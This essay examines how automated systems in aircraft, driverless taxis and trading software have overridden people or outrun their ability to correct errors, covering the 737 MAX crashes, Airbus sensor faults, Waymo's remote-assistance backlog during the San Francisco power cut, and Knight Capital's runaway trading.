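Lufthansa 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014. According to the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze about eight minutes into the flight, at a little over 4 degrees. This did no harm at first. But as the Mach number rose, AlphaProt, the angle of attack at which stall protection activates, fell below the frozen reading, and the computers wrongly detected that the aircraft was close to a stall.

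The copilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. The protection then pushed the nose down, even though he pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back. After about 45 seconds he said the aircraft was barely responding. The commander took over, pulled the stick all the way back and leveled off at around 27,000 feet, after descending about 4,000 feet. The computers had compared the three sensors and rejected the only working one because it disagreed with the other two.

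For most of the next hour, the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back. The crew had no procedure for this in their emergency handbook, so they exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who had the sensor readings from an automatic report. The technicians first suggested switching off data unit 3, which was working correctly, and nothing changed. They then realized that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen and wrote that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew did so 55 minutes after the trouble began. The aircraft switched to alternate law, the protection stopped, and the flight landed safely.

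A month later Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened. It warned that in some cases even holding the stick fully back might not stop the descent. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure compulsory the next day.

Two sensors had also frozen together on an earlier A320 flight, which crashed near Perpignan, France, in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. Flight Safety Foundation reports that water had entered the sensors during rinsing three days before the flight. The crew wanted to check the low-speed protection, but the frozen readings kept it from working, and the aircraft stalled. A common-cause failure can therefore disable a protection that pilots need or activate one unnecessarily.

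### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was an updated version of a 1960s design, not a fly-by-wire aircraft with soft limits. Its larger engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called MCAS to make the control column feel the way certification rules required. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose. It could move the tail 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. A pilot could reverse this with a thumb switch, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS acted again.

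MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On Lion Air 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use read 21 degrees too high. The captain countered the software more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft hit the sea about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. Even with a third pilot in the cockpit, they needed more than three minutes to work out that they could use two switches to cut electrical power to the tail's trim motor. They then adjusted the tail by hand and reached Jakarta, but they left the most useful details out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

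None of these pilots knew about MCAS. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the approval of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It reasoned that crews would treat any fault as a runaway trim motor, for which they already had a checklist. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, criticized Boeing for not testing that assumption with the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off. On Lion Air 610 the captain's column shook throughout the flight, falsely warning of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. A congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

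After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots about the cutoff switches. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 used them within about a minute of the first MCAS command. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying so fast, with its engines still at takeoff power, that the crew could not turn the hand wheel. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. American and French investigators objected that the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew's handling of speed and thrust. They had a point, but the crew found the right switches much faster than the Lion Air pilots who survived.

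Regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises, and never moves the tail too far for a pilot to counter by pulling on the column. Pilots now also train for MCAS in a simulator.

### One dive and 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice from the French investigation agency BEA based on American information, says the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The NTSB's preliminary report, summarized in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, lists 22 minor injuries and a loss of about 100 feet. The crew diverted to Tampa. JetBlue traced the dive to one of the two elevator aileron computers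 (ELACs), which help move the control surfaces, and replaced it, according to a maintenance report in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in these computers. On 28 November EASA (2025) issued an emergency order to replace version L104 with version L103+, and the FAA (2026) issued a matching order the same day. In the worst case, the tail surfaces might move in a way that could overstress the aircraft, according to a passage that Homo Aeroportus (2025) copied to an aviation forum in *EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320*. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that operators of about 6,000 aircraft hurried to make the change that weekend. About 545 of the aircraft were American, according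 to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

One minor accident led to a fix across thousands of aircraft within days, but they all needed it because they ran the same vulnerable version of the software.

The cause remains in dispute. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. Their lawyers point out that the French notice mentions a switchover between ELACs but not radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. That is weak evidence against Airbus's explanation, because the notice gives the probable time of the dive, and radiation might still have caused it.

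### Whether the crew could find the switch

| Flight | What the computers registered | What the crew could do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa 2904 | An aircraft that had not landed | Break off the landing, but not release the brakes | 9 seconds until the spoilers and reversers unlocked |
| Qantas 72 | A dangerously high angle of attack | Recover afterward | Under 2 seconds |
| Lufthansa 1829 | An aircraft close to a stall | Hold the stick back, then switch off a data unit | About 90 seconds to level off, 55 minutes to remove the cause |
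| Lion Air 610 | An angle 21 degrees too high | Use the thumb switch or cut power to the trim motor | About 12 minutes from takeoff to impact |
| Ethiopian 302 | A very high angle | The same, but turning the hand wheel became too hard | 6 minutes from takeoff to impact |
| JetBlue 1230 | Not established | Nothing before the autopilot corrected it | 4 to 5 seconds |

The 737 pilots had an easier way to disconnect the faulty system than the Lufthansa crew did. The 737's cutoff switches were next to the throttles, and a familiar checklist covered them. The Lufthansa crew had to switch off a data unit for a purpose their handbook did not mention. Yet the Lufthansa crew survived and both 737 crews died, so having an off switch was not enough to prevent a crash.

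Height explains much of this. The frozen sensors caused trouble only at a high Mach number, which an airliner reaches well above the ground, and the commander could hold the aircraft level while others looked for the cause. MCAS could act as soon as the pilots raised the flaps after takeoff, when the aircraft was a few thousand feet or less above the ground. Each time it acted, it also increased the force the crew had to overcome.

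Pilots can recognize a system's failure more easily if they know the system exists. The first Lion Air crew worked out what to do without that knowledge, but they had an extra pilot to help. The Ethiopian crew had Boeing's warning and used the switches quickly, but by then the switches alone could not restore control. In the inequality for recourse, the warning shortened the time they needed to notice and decide, but the remedy still took too long.

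### What protection prevents

Accident files, including these cases, leave out most of the times the software helped. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 that lost speed on its approach to Paris in July 2012 without the crew noticing, until the protection engaged. BEA's *Perturbation du signal ILS lors de l’approche* (2015) describes an A320 that abandoned its approach to Hamburg, during which a related protection called "alpha floor" engaged, which adds engine power automatically. Neither aircraft was damaged.

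In January 2009, US Airways 1549, an A320 without working engines, ditched successfully in the Hudson River in New York. The NTSB found that the aircraft's flight-envelope protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. It also noted that the software had softened his last nose-up commands, so the aircraft did not respond to them fully.

Investigators can count how often a protection engages, but they have to guess how many of those crews would have recovered without it. Airbus instead publishes accident statistics by aircraft generation, in which fly-by-wire airliners with envelope protection have far fewer fatal losses of control per flight than the generation before them. The newer aircraft also have better displays and warnings, so protection does not explain the whole difference. Because Airbus groups the Boeing 777 and 787 with its own aircraft, the comparison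 cannot show whether hard limits are safer than soft ones.

The harm is easier to estimate, and it was small. Upsets like the Qantas one happened less than once in 28 million flight hours, and killed no one. If angle-of-attack protection prevented even one fatal crash in that time, it was probably worth having on those aircraft, despite the flaw. MCAS had a far worse record, with two fatal crashes in less than two years of service. The case for overruling pilots therefore depends heavily on which software does it and how many sensors must be wrong before it acts.

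### Flying with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have also proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise phase of long flights while the other sleeps outside the cockpit. EASA commissioned a study of the idea from Dutch and German aerospace centers. The resulting *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate "an equivalent level of safety" to having two pilots at the controls.

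The difficulty described in the study involves the other pilot as much as the machine, because two pilots check each other's decisions. In one of the study's simulator experiments, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back. On Lufthansa 1829, the commander took over from a copilot who had struggled with the stick for 45 seconds.

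A pilot can also notice when a colleague falls ill. In the simulator study with captains who pretended to be incapacitated, noticing took 90 seconds on average, but Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could reliably do as well. Fatigue is another risk: when crews flew alone for part of a simulated flight, 80 percent reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly dozed off.

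A pilot who has just been woken can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes, so waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a full crew. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask. The pilot flying alone may also need the toilet, since a solo stretch could last about two and a half hours and healthy pilots go about every two hours on average.

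More encouragingly, crews who had just cut short a solo period handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. But the experiment was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. The manufacturers had also withheld details of the systems they plan to use. Supporters of flying with one pilot awake have therefore yet to show that it is as safe as flying with two, though the study does not prove that it is more dangerous.

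EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, the agency said more research and new technology were needed (AIN, 2025, *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research*). It does not expect fully single-pilot airline flights within a decade (AFM, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*). The international pilots' federation IFALPA has its members' jobs to protect, but could still be right. It goes further than EASA and doubts that anyone could ever manage the risks.

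### The aircraft that landed itself

The best evidence that software can replace an absent pilot comes from small aircraft. In an emergency, Garmin's Autoland takes over, chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands the plane. It can start automatically, or a passenger can press a button. By October 2026 it was on more than 2,500 aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), but it had only one recorded use in a real emergency.

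Garmin Autoland first activated in service on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. Both pilots put on oxygen masks, and neither was incapacitated, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. The system engaged anyway because the cabin pressure had fallen too far. Its automated voice then announced over the radio that a pilot was incapacitated, according to a recording cited in AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

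The pilots could have taken back control. According to JustHelicopters' *Pilot was not incapacitated during first Garmin Autoland use*, they chose not to because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

Leaving aside Garmin's test landings, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The operator told King Air Magazine that the pilots monitored the system throughout and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned, so this success also doesn't show what would have happened with nobody able to fly. Still, Autoland doesn't have to be very reliable to be the better option for a passenger whose only pilot has collapsed and who would otherwise have to try to land an unfamiliar aircraft.

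## Driverless cars and the people who assist them remotely

Waymo's driverless taxis still rely on people. The company had about 3,000 of these taxis in February 2026. About 70 people were on duty at any time to answer the cars' requests for advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for roughly 43 cars, which is enough as long as few cars need help at once.

### How a car gets advice

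Remote assistance is the work of staff at a distance who answer a driverless car's questions or advise it, usually without steering it. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how theirs worked. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a request roughly like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane.
2. Its software sends a request, which goes to a free agent with a certificate for that kind of question.
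3. The car may slow down or stop while it waits, but the software stays in charge. Most of the time it resolves the question before anyone answers.
4. Otherwise, the agent reviews the scene and sends back a fact or a suggestion, such as a path around the obstacle.
5. The software follows the advice, delays it or rejects it, and the agent moves on to another car.

Waymo puts the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds". A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds when the agent is in the Philippines, where about half of the agents work. Most of the wait is therefore for an agent to become free, look and decide. In a Waymo video, a car delays taking the path an agent suggested because a cyclist is about to enter that path.

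Waymo's agents have mainly two of the seven powers a person can hold over a control loop, the powers to approve and to correct. They do not watch the cars continuously, and they cannot drive them. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had been used only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control. As a last resort, they can take over a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which saves waiting for someone to fetch it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows only advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that a truck that gets no answer should still make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway.

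All the companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That protects passengers from an agent's mistake only if the software can recognize the mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. An agent had given the car wrong information, and the software, which made the final decision, repeated the mistake.

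The report also criticizes Waymo for using agents overseas, partly because their signals take longer to reach the cars. This is one of its weaker points. The research it cites found that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents do not drive, and an extra tenth of a second matters little to someone suggesting a way around a parked truck.

Its most important finding is that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging its software, because the software resolves most requests without help. That is a fair objection to the raw number, but Waymo could publish how often an agent's advice changed what a car did, and how often the change was for the better, much as Google once did for its test drivers' takeovers.

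### Who else steps in

Remote agents are only some of the people on whom a driverless taxi depends.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Passengers | Ask the car to pull over, or call for help |
| Waymo's event response team | Deals with collisions, talks to police and riders, and arranges towing |
| Roadside crews | Recover cars that cannot continue |
| Police and firefighters | Direct traffic by hand, close roads, and deal with cars that are in the way |
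| Road workers | Close lanes with cones, signs and vehicles |
| Test specialists | Sit in the car while the company tries out changes |

Waymo pays some of the people who help its cars, but not the police officers, firefighters and road workers. By December 2025 it had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidizing the companies. An hour that an officer spends on a stuck taxi costs the taxi company nothing, so it has less reason than it should to keep its cars from getting stuck.

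### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. American drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do the same. But the cars sometimes also asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution dating from the service's early days.

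Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They also sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The streets were already jammed, and police were directing traffic. City officials told residents to stay at home. Waymo then suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

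Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith suggested three possibilities. The power cut might have knocked out the wireless link, the cars might have rejected everything the agents proposed, or the company might have had no good way of handling more requests than its staff could answer. Waymo's account fits the last possibility, though it leaves out how long the cars waited and how many were stuck. Smith also noticed in pictures from that day that some taxis were blocking others. If each car waits for its own answer, an agent may respond to one car while the car blocking it is still in the queue.

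Under the engineering standard for automated cars, a level 4 car needs no human driver within set conditions and can bring itself to a reasonably safe stop, while a level 3 car needs a person who is ready to take over. Smith also wrote that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not. The label matters in practice because a company that sells a level 4 service is promising that nobody has to be available.

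### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo has published how many agents it has on duty, but not how many requests they receive or how long each one takes. Its figure of 70 agents is for February 2026, two months after the power cut. The following calculation uses that figure, and its other inputs are invented.

Suppose that all 70 agents are working on San Francisco, and that in the confusion each request takes two minutes. Together they can answer 35 requests a minute. If the cars send 60 a minute, then

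growth of the queue = 60 − 35 = 25 requests a minute

After 20 minutes, 500 cars are waiting. At 35 answers a minute, a car that joins the queue at that point will wait about 14 minutes. The table shows what happens at other rates.

| Requests a minute | Cars waiting after 20 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Few or none | Short |
| 40 | 100 | About 3 minutes |
| 60 | 500 | About 14 minutes |
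| 90 | 1,100 | About 31 minutes |

If requests rise from 30 a minute to 40, a service that was keeping up falls further behind every minute. The queue also remains after the surge ends. If requests drop from 60 a minute to 20, the agents reduce the backlog by only 15 a minute and need another 33 minutes to clear it.

A real queue would behave somewhat differently. A waiting car cannot cross another intersection, so it stops producing new requests, and the queue can never exceed the number of cars in the city. That makes the table too pessimistic at its lower end. But a stopped car may block others, which then need help too. Also, not every agent can answer every question, because Waymo requires a separate certificate for each type.

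The two-minute figure is also much longer than the few seconds that Waymo describes as typical. If each request took 15 seconds, 70 agents could answer 280 a minute. The 7,000 crossings, spread evenly over ten hours, would produce only about 12 a minute. The agents could have kept up with that, so the requests must have arrived in bursts, taken much longer than usual, or gone to far fewer than 70 people. Waymo described a "concentrated spike". The average of a few seconds that it later reported to Markey is compatible with very long waits on one afternoon.

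This sort of delay can also fail to trigger a fallback state. Waymo designed its cars to look for a safe place to pull over if they lose the connection to the agents. In a backlog, the connection still works but the answer comes late. A car could treat a long wait like a lost connection and leave the traffic lane, but in its account Waymo mentions cars pulling over only after it had decided to suspend the service.

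### Waymo's remedy

A company in this position can hire more agents, put fewer cars on the road, or program the cars to send fewer requests for help. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. Waymo mainly chose to reduce requests. It began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and to keep updating its training for emergency workers.

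That means fewer human checks. Whether this makes the cars more dangerous depends on how many mistakes the checks were catching. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misjudges one dark intersection in 1,000 and that agents catch half of its mistakes. If they checked all 7,000 crossings, they would prevent three or four mistakes, perhaps one of which would have caused a collision. But the checks also helped to block streets that ambulances and fire engines needed. If the agents nearly always replied that the car could go, Waymo was right to drop many of the checks, but it has not published how often they gave a different answer.

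The remedy also applies only to power cuts. A car notified of one can treat a dark signal as expected. In a flood or an earthquake, the cars may send a burst of different questions to the same 70 or so agents. Reducing the number of available cars when the agents fall behind would help in all of these cases, but it would take taxis away from people who might want to leave.

### More than 100 stopped cars in Wuhan

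The San Francisco cars could reach their remote assistants, but on 31 March 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the roads in Wuhan after losing contact with the company's servers. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The help lines also failed, so passengers like Lu Guanggu could not reach anyone who might have moved the car.

Baidu's fallback of halting on the spot may be the least bad choice for a single car with a broken sensor, since other drivers can steer around it and a crew can collect it. It is a much worse choice when 100 cars halt at once, some of them on fast roads. The designers seem to have chosen the fallback with a single car in mind.

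Baidu had still not explained by early September why the cars lost contact, so outsiders could not tell whether the cause was a faulty update, an overloaded server or something else, or whether another company's cars could fail in the same way. Chinese authorities paused new permits for driverless cars after the stoppage. Baidu's service returned to parts of Wuhan after about four months, according to FintecDaily.

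The Wuhan failure is a clear example of a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units at once, and it appears to have disabled the safeguards as well. A passenger in a stopped taxi has three ways to get help: the car's own software, the company's staff, and the emergency button or telephone line. If all three depend on the same company's systems, one fault could disable them all. Waymo spreads its agents over four sites in two countries and can move work between them, which protects it if a building loses power but not if the fault is in software that all four sites use.

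American companies say their cars would do better than Baidu's did. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora all told Markey that their vehicles can pull over without advice from anyone. That is a better fallback than stopping in the lane, if there is somewhere to pull over and 100 cars on the same road do not all need the same space.

### Closed lanes and a police car

The cars requested help too often during the San Francisco power cut, but they seem to have requested it too rarely on California's freeways the following November.

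That month, three Waymo cars drove into a part of US Route 101 near Burlingame that road crews had closed for construction. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to get past a traffic break, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Officers use these breaks to clear debris or to slow drivers before they reach an accident. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It told the broadcaster KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

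Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the cars hit nothing (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). But construction workers rely on the closure to keep traffic out, and may be standing with their backs to the road. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere else. It had been offering them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so for now its freeway cars have a human driver again.

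On 20 November Waymo recalled its robotaxis over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. It is carrying out the recall with a software update (Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A freeway restriction remains until Waymo shows the state that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo had tried to fix this problem before. Its cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, after which the state imposed restrictions and the company made corrections. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars for the same reason. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November order was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California. A company can send a correction to every car at once, as defenders of full automation point out, but the correction also has to cover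 the next case, and a lane closure can be marked in many ways, such as by a row of cones, a truck with an arrow on it, or a worker with a flag.

None of these reports mentions whether the cars requested advice from an agent. Remote assistance starts with a request from the car, and Waymo's agents do not watch for trouble, so a car whose software wrongly treats a closed lane as open will get no help, however many agents are available. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found the same problem in a language model whose confidence gave little indication of when it was wrong.

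The police officers and construction workers could see the mistake. Officers usually intervene by waving, holding up a hand or swinging a patrol car across the road, and they depend on drivers to understand these signals. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but the first time he met one, he slowed down and stayed behind the officer. A human driver doesn't need a rule for this. The highway patrol managed to hold the Waymo back, but an officer trying to control several lanes with one patrol car may not be able to chase a vehicle that keeps looking for a gap.

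A rule for how driverless cars should respond to someone directing traffic is hard to write. Hogan asks what a car should do if it loses sight of that person, if the person isn't a police officer, or if an officer sends it toward a freeway it isn't allowed to use. The second case is also a security problem, because a thief could direct a car that obeys anyone who waves.

The recall also bears on Waymo's remedy for power cuts, which was to have its cars cross dark intersections more decisively, with fewer checks by an agent. When San Francisco's signals went dark, police took over some of the intersections, so the cars need to be good at noticing an officer standing in the road. Waymo recalled its cars eleven months after announcing the remedy because they were not good enough at noticing officers in intersections.

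### Waymo's crash record

Even so, Waymo's driverless cars have a very good crash record. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Crashes avoided |
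|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer | 36 |

The first row means that Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, when human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The largest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. The smallest is in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, which makes sense because even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

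Waymo did this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and that anyone can download. For human drivers, it used police records. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury figure to account for them. It did not raise the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes its own cars look slightly worse. It also adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. San Francisco's busy center has more crashes per mile than its suburbs, so comparing taxis that drive mostly downtown with human drivers across the whole region would be unfair to the taxis.

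The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes of driverless and test cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that was 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had, and Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

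Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two figures measure different things, since most of the crashes the IIHS counted hurt nobody. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, without the adjustment for busy streets, so their San Francisco figure probably understates Waymo's advantage there. The choice of method can clearly change the result a good deal, but Waymo does better overall under both.

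These results call for caution. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car was empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, drowsy and distracted ones, and a sober, careful driver would be harder to beat. Teoh and colleagues add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service safe.

The omissions in these comparisons matter more here. Both exclude freeways from the human benchmark, so they cannot show whether Waymo is safer on freeways, where California has stopped it. Both count only crashes, so they omit a taxi that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes, or three cars that drive through a construction site and hit no one. If a Waymo stops in a traffic lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo's comparison also leaves out that crash, because nothing touched the Waymo. This exclusion is not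 deceptive, since police records treat human drivers the same way, but human drivers rarely stop in a traffic lane to wait for advice.

### Crashing less and failing together

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on an average day and still cause serious trouble on a rare one, because a per-mile average doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless taxis, and each gets stuck in traffic on one day in 1,000. If the cars get stuck independently, about one gets stuck each day, and a crew fetches it. The chance of more than ten getting stuck on the same day is about one in 100 million.

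Now suppose that the cars get stuck only because of a shared fault, which stops all 1,000 on one day in 1,000. The average is still one stuck car a day, and the failure rate per mile is the same. But on the day of the fault, 1,000 cars are stuck in the road. If the city has 20 crews and each needs half an hour per car, clearing the streets will take 25 hours.

Human drivers also helped to jam San Francisco when the lights failed, and snow can strand thousands of them at once. But they do not all stop at the same instant because a server is down, and a driver who is blocking an ambulance can usually see it and move. Every car with a driver has someone in it to deal with problems, whereas Waymo's 3,000 cars shared 70 people.

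Mileage is poor evidence about such days. Each of Waymo's 271 million miles is a small test of whether its cars avoid ordinary crashes, but a whole power cut counts as only one test, and there have not been many. Even if all power cuts were alike and a fleet had come through ten without trouble, we could be 95 percent confident only that it would fail in fewer than about one in four. Waymo reported that its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller power cuts, but this was a poor guide to how they would work in a much larger one.

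Avoiding 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths matters more than a great many traffic jams, and it would be a mistake to put drivers back into every taxi because of one Saturday's disruption. But the bad days so far were fairly mild, and none came during an evacuation of San Francisco. Before the power cut, Smith and a fellow legal scholar, Matt Wansley, had called for plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote agents, stalled cars blocking the road, and cities in which many people have no other way to travel. Local officials would need to help write these plans, since they know their streets and have little say over the cars.

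The fleet will also be larger next time. Waymo expects its cars to make fewer requests for help per mile as its software improves, so it does not plan to hire agents in proportion to its cars. That is sensible for ordinary days, when the cars need help at different times. In a citywide emergency, most of them may need it within the same few minutes, and the number of agents on duty will matter more than the average number of requests. No one can tell from the crash record how few agents would be enough, because Waymo's cars drove all the miles it covers with agents on call.

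## Trading, cloud and benefits systems that people could not stop or correct in time

Having enough people on duty does not guarantee that they can stop or correct an error in time. At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, senior staff saw the trouble build up on their screens, but their program traded faster than they could work out what was wrong. Facebook had plenty of engineers, but the fault they had to repair had also disabled their tools. In Michigan and Australia, automated systems sent many thousands of people false notices that they owed the government money. Those errors went on for months or years, but many of the people could not find out what they had supposedly done or get the decision changed.

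### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August it accidentally traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, which cost it over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the accident to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

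The program at fault, called SMARS, sent customers' orders to the exchanges and could split one large "parent" order into many smaller "child" orders. An old feature called Power Peg had also split orders this way, and it counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending child orders even after it had filled the parent order.

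In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. As a result, the flag started the new feature on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

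When the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, resulting in about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

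Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Someone who had read and understood the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server.

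After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position growing in an account Knight used to hold unmatched trades. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

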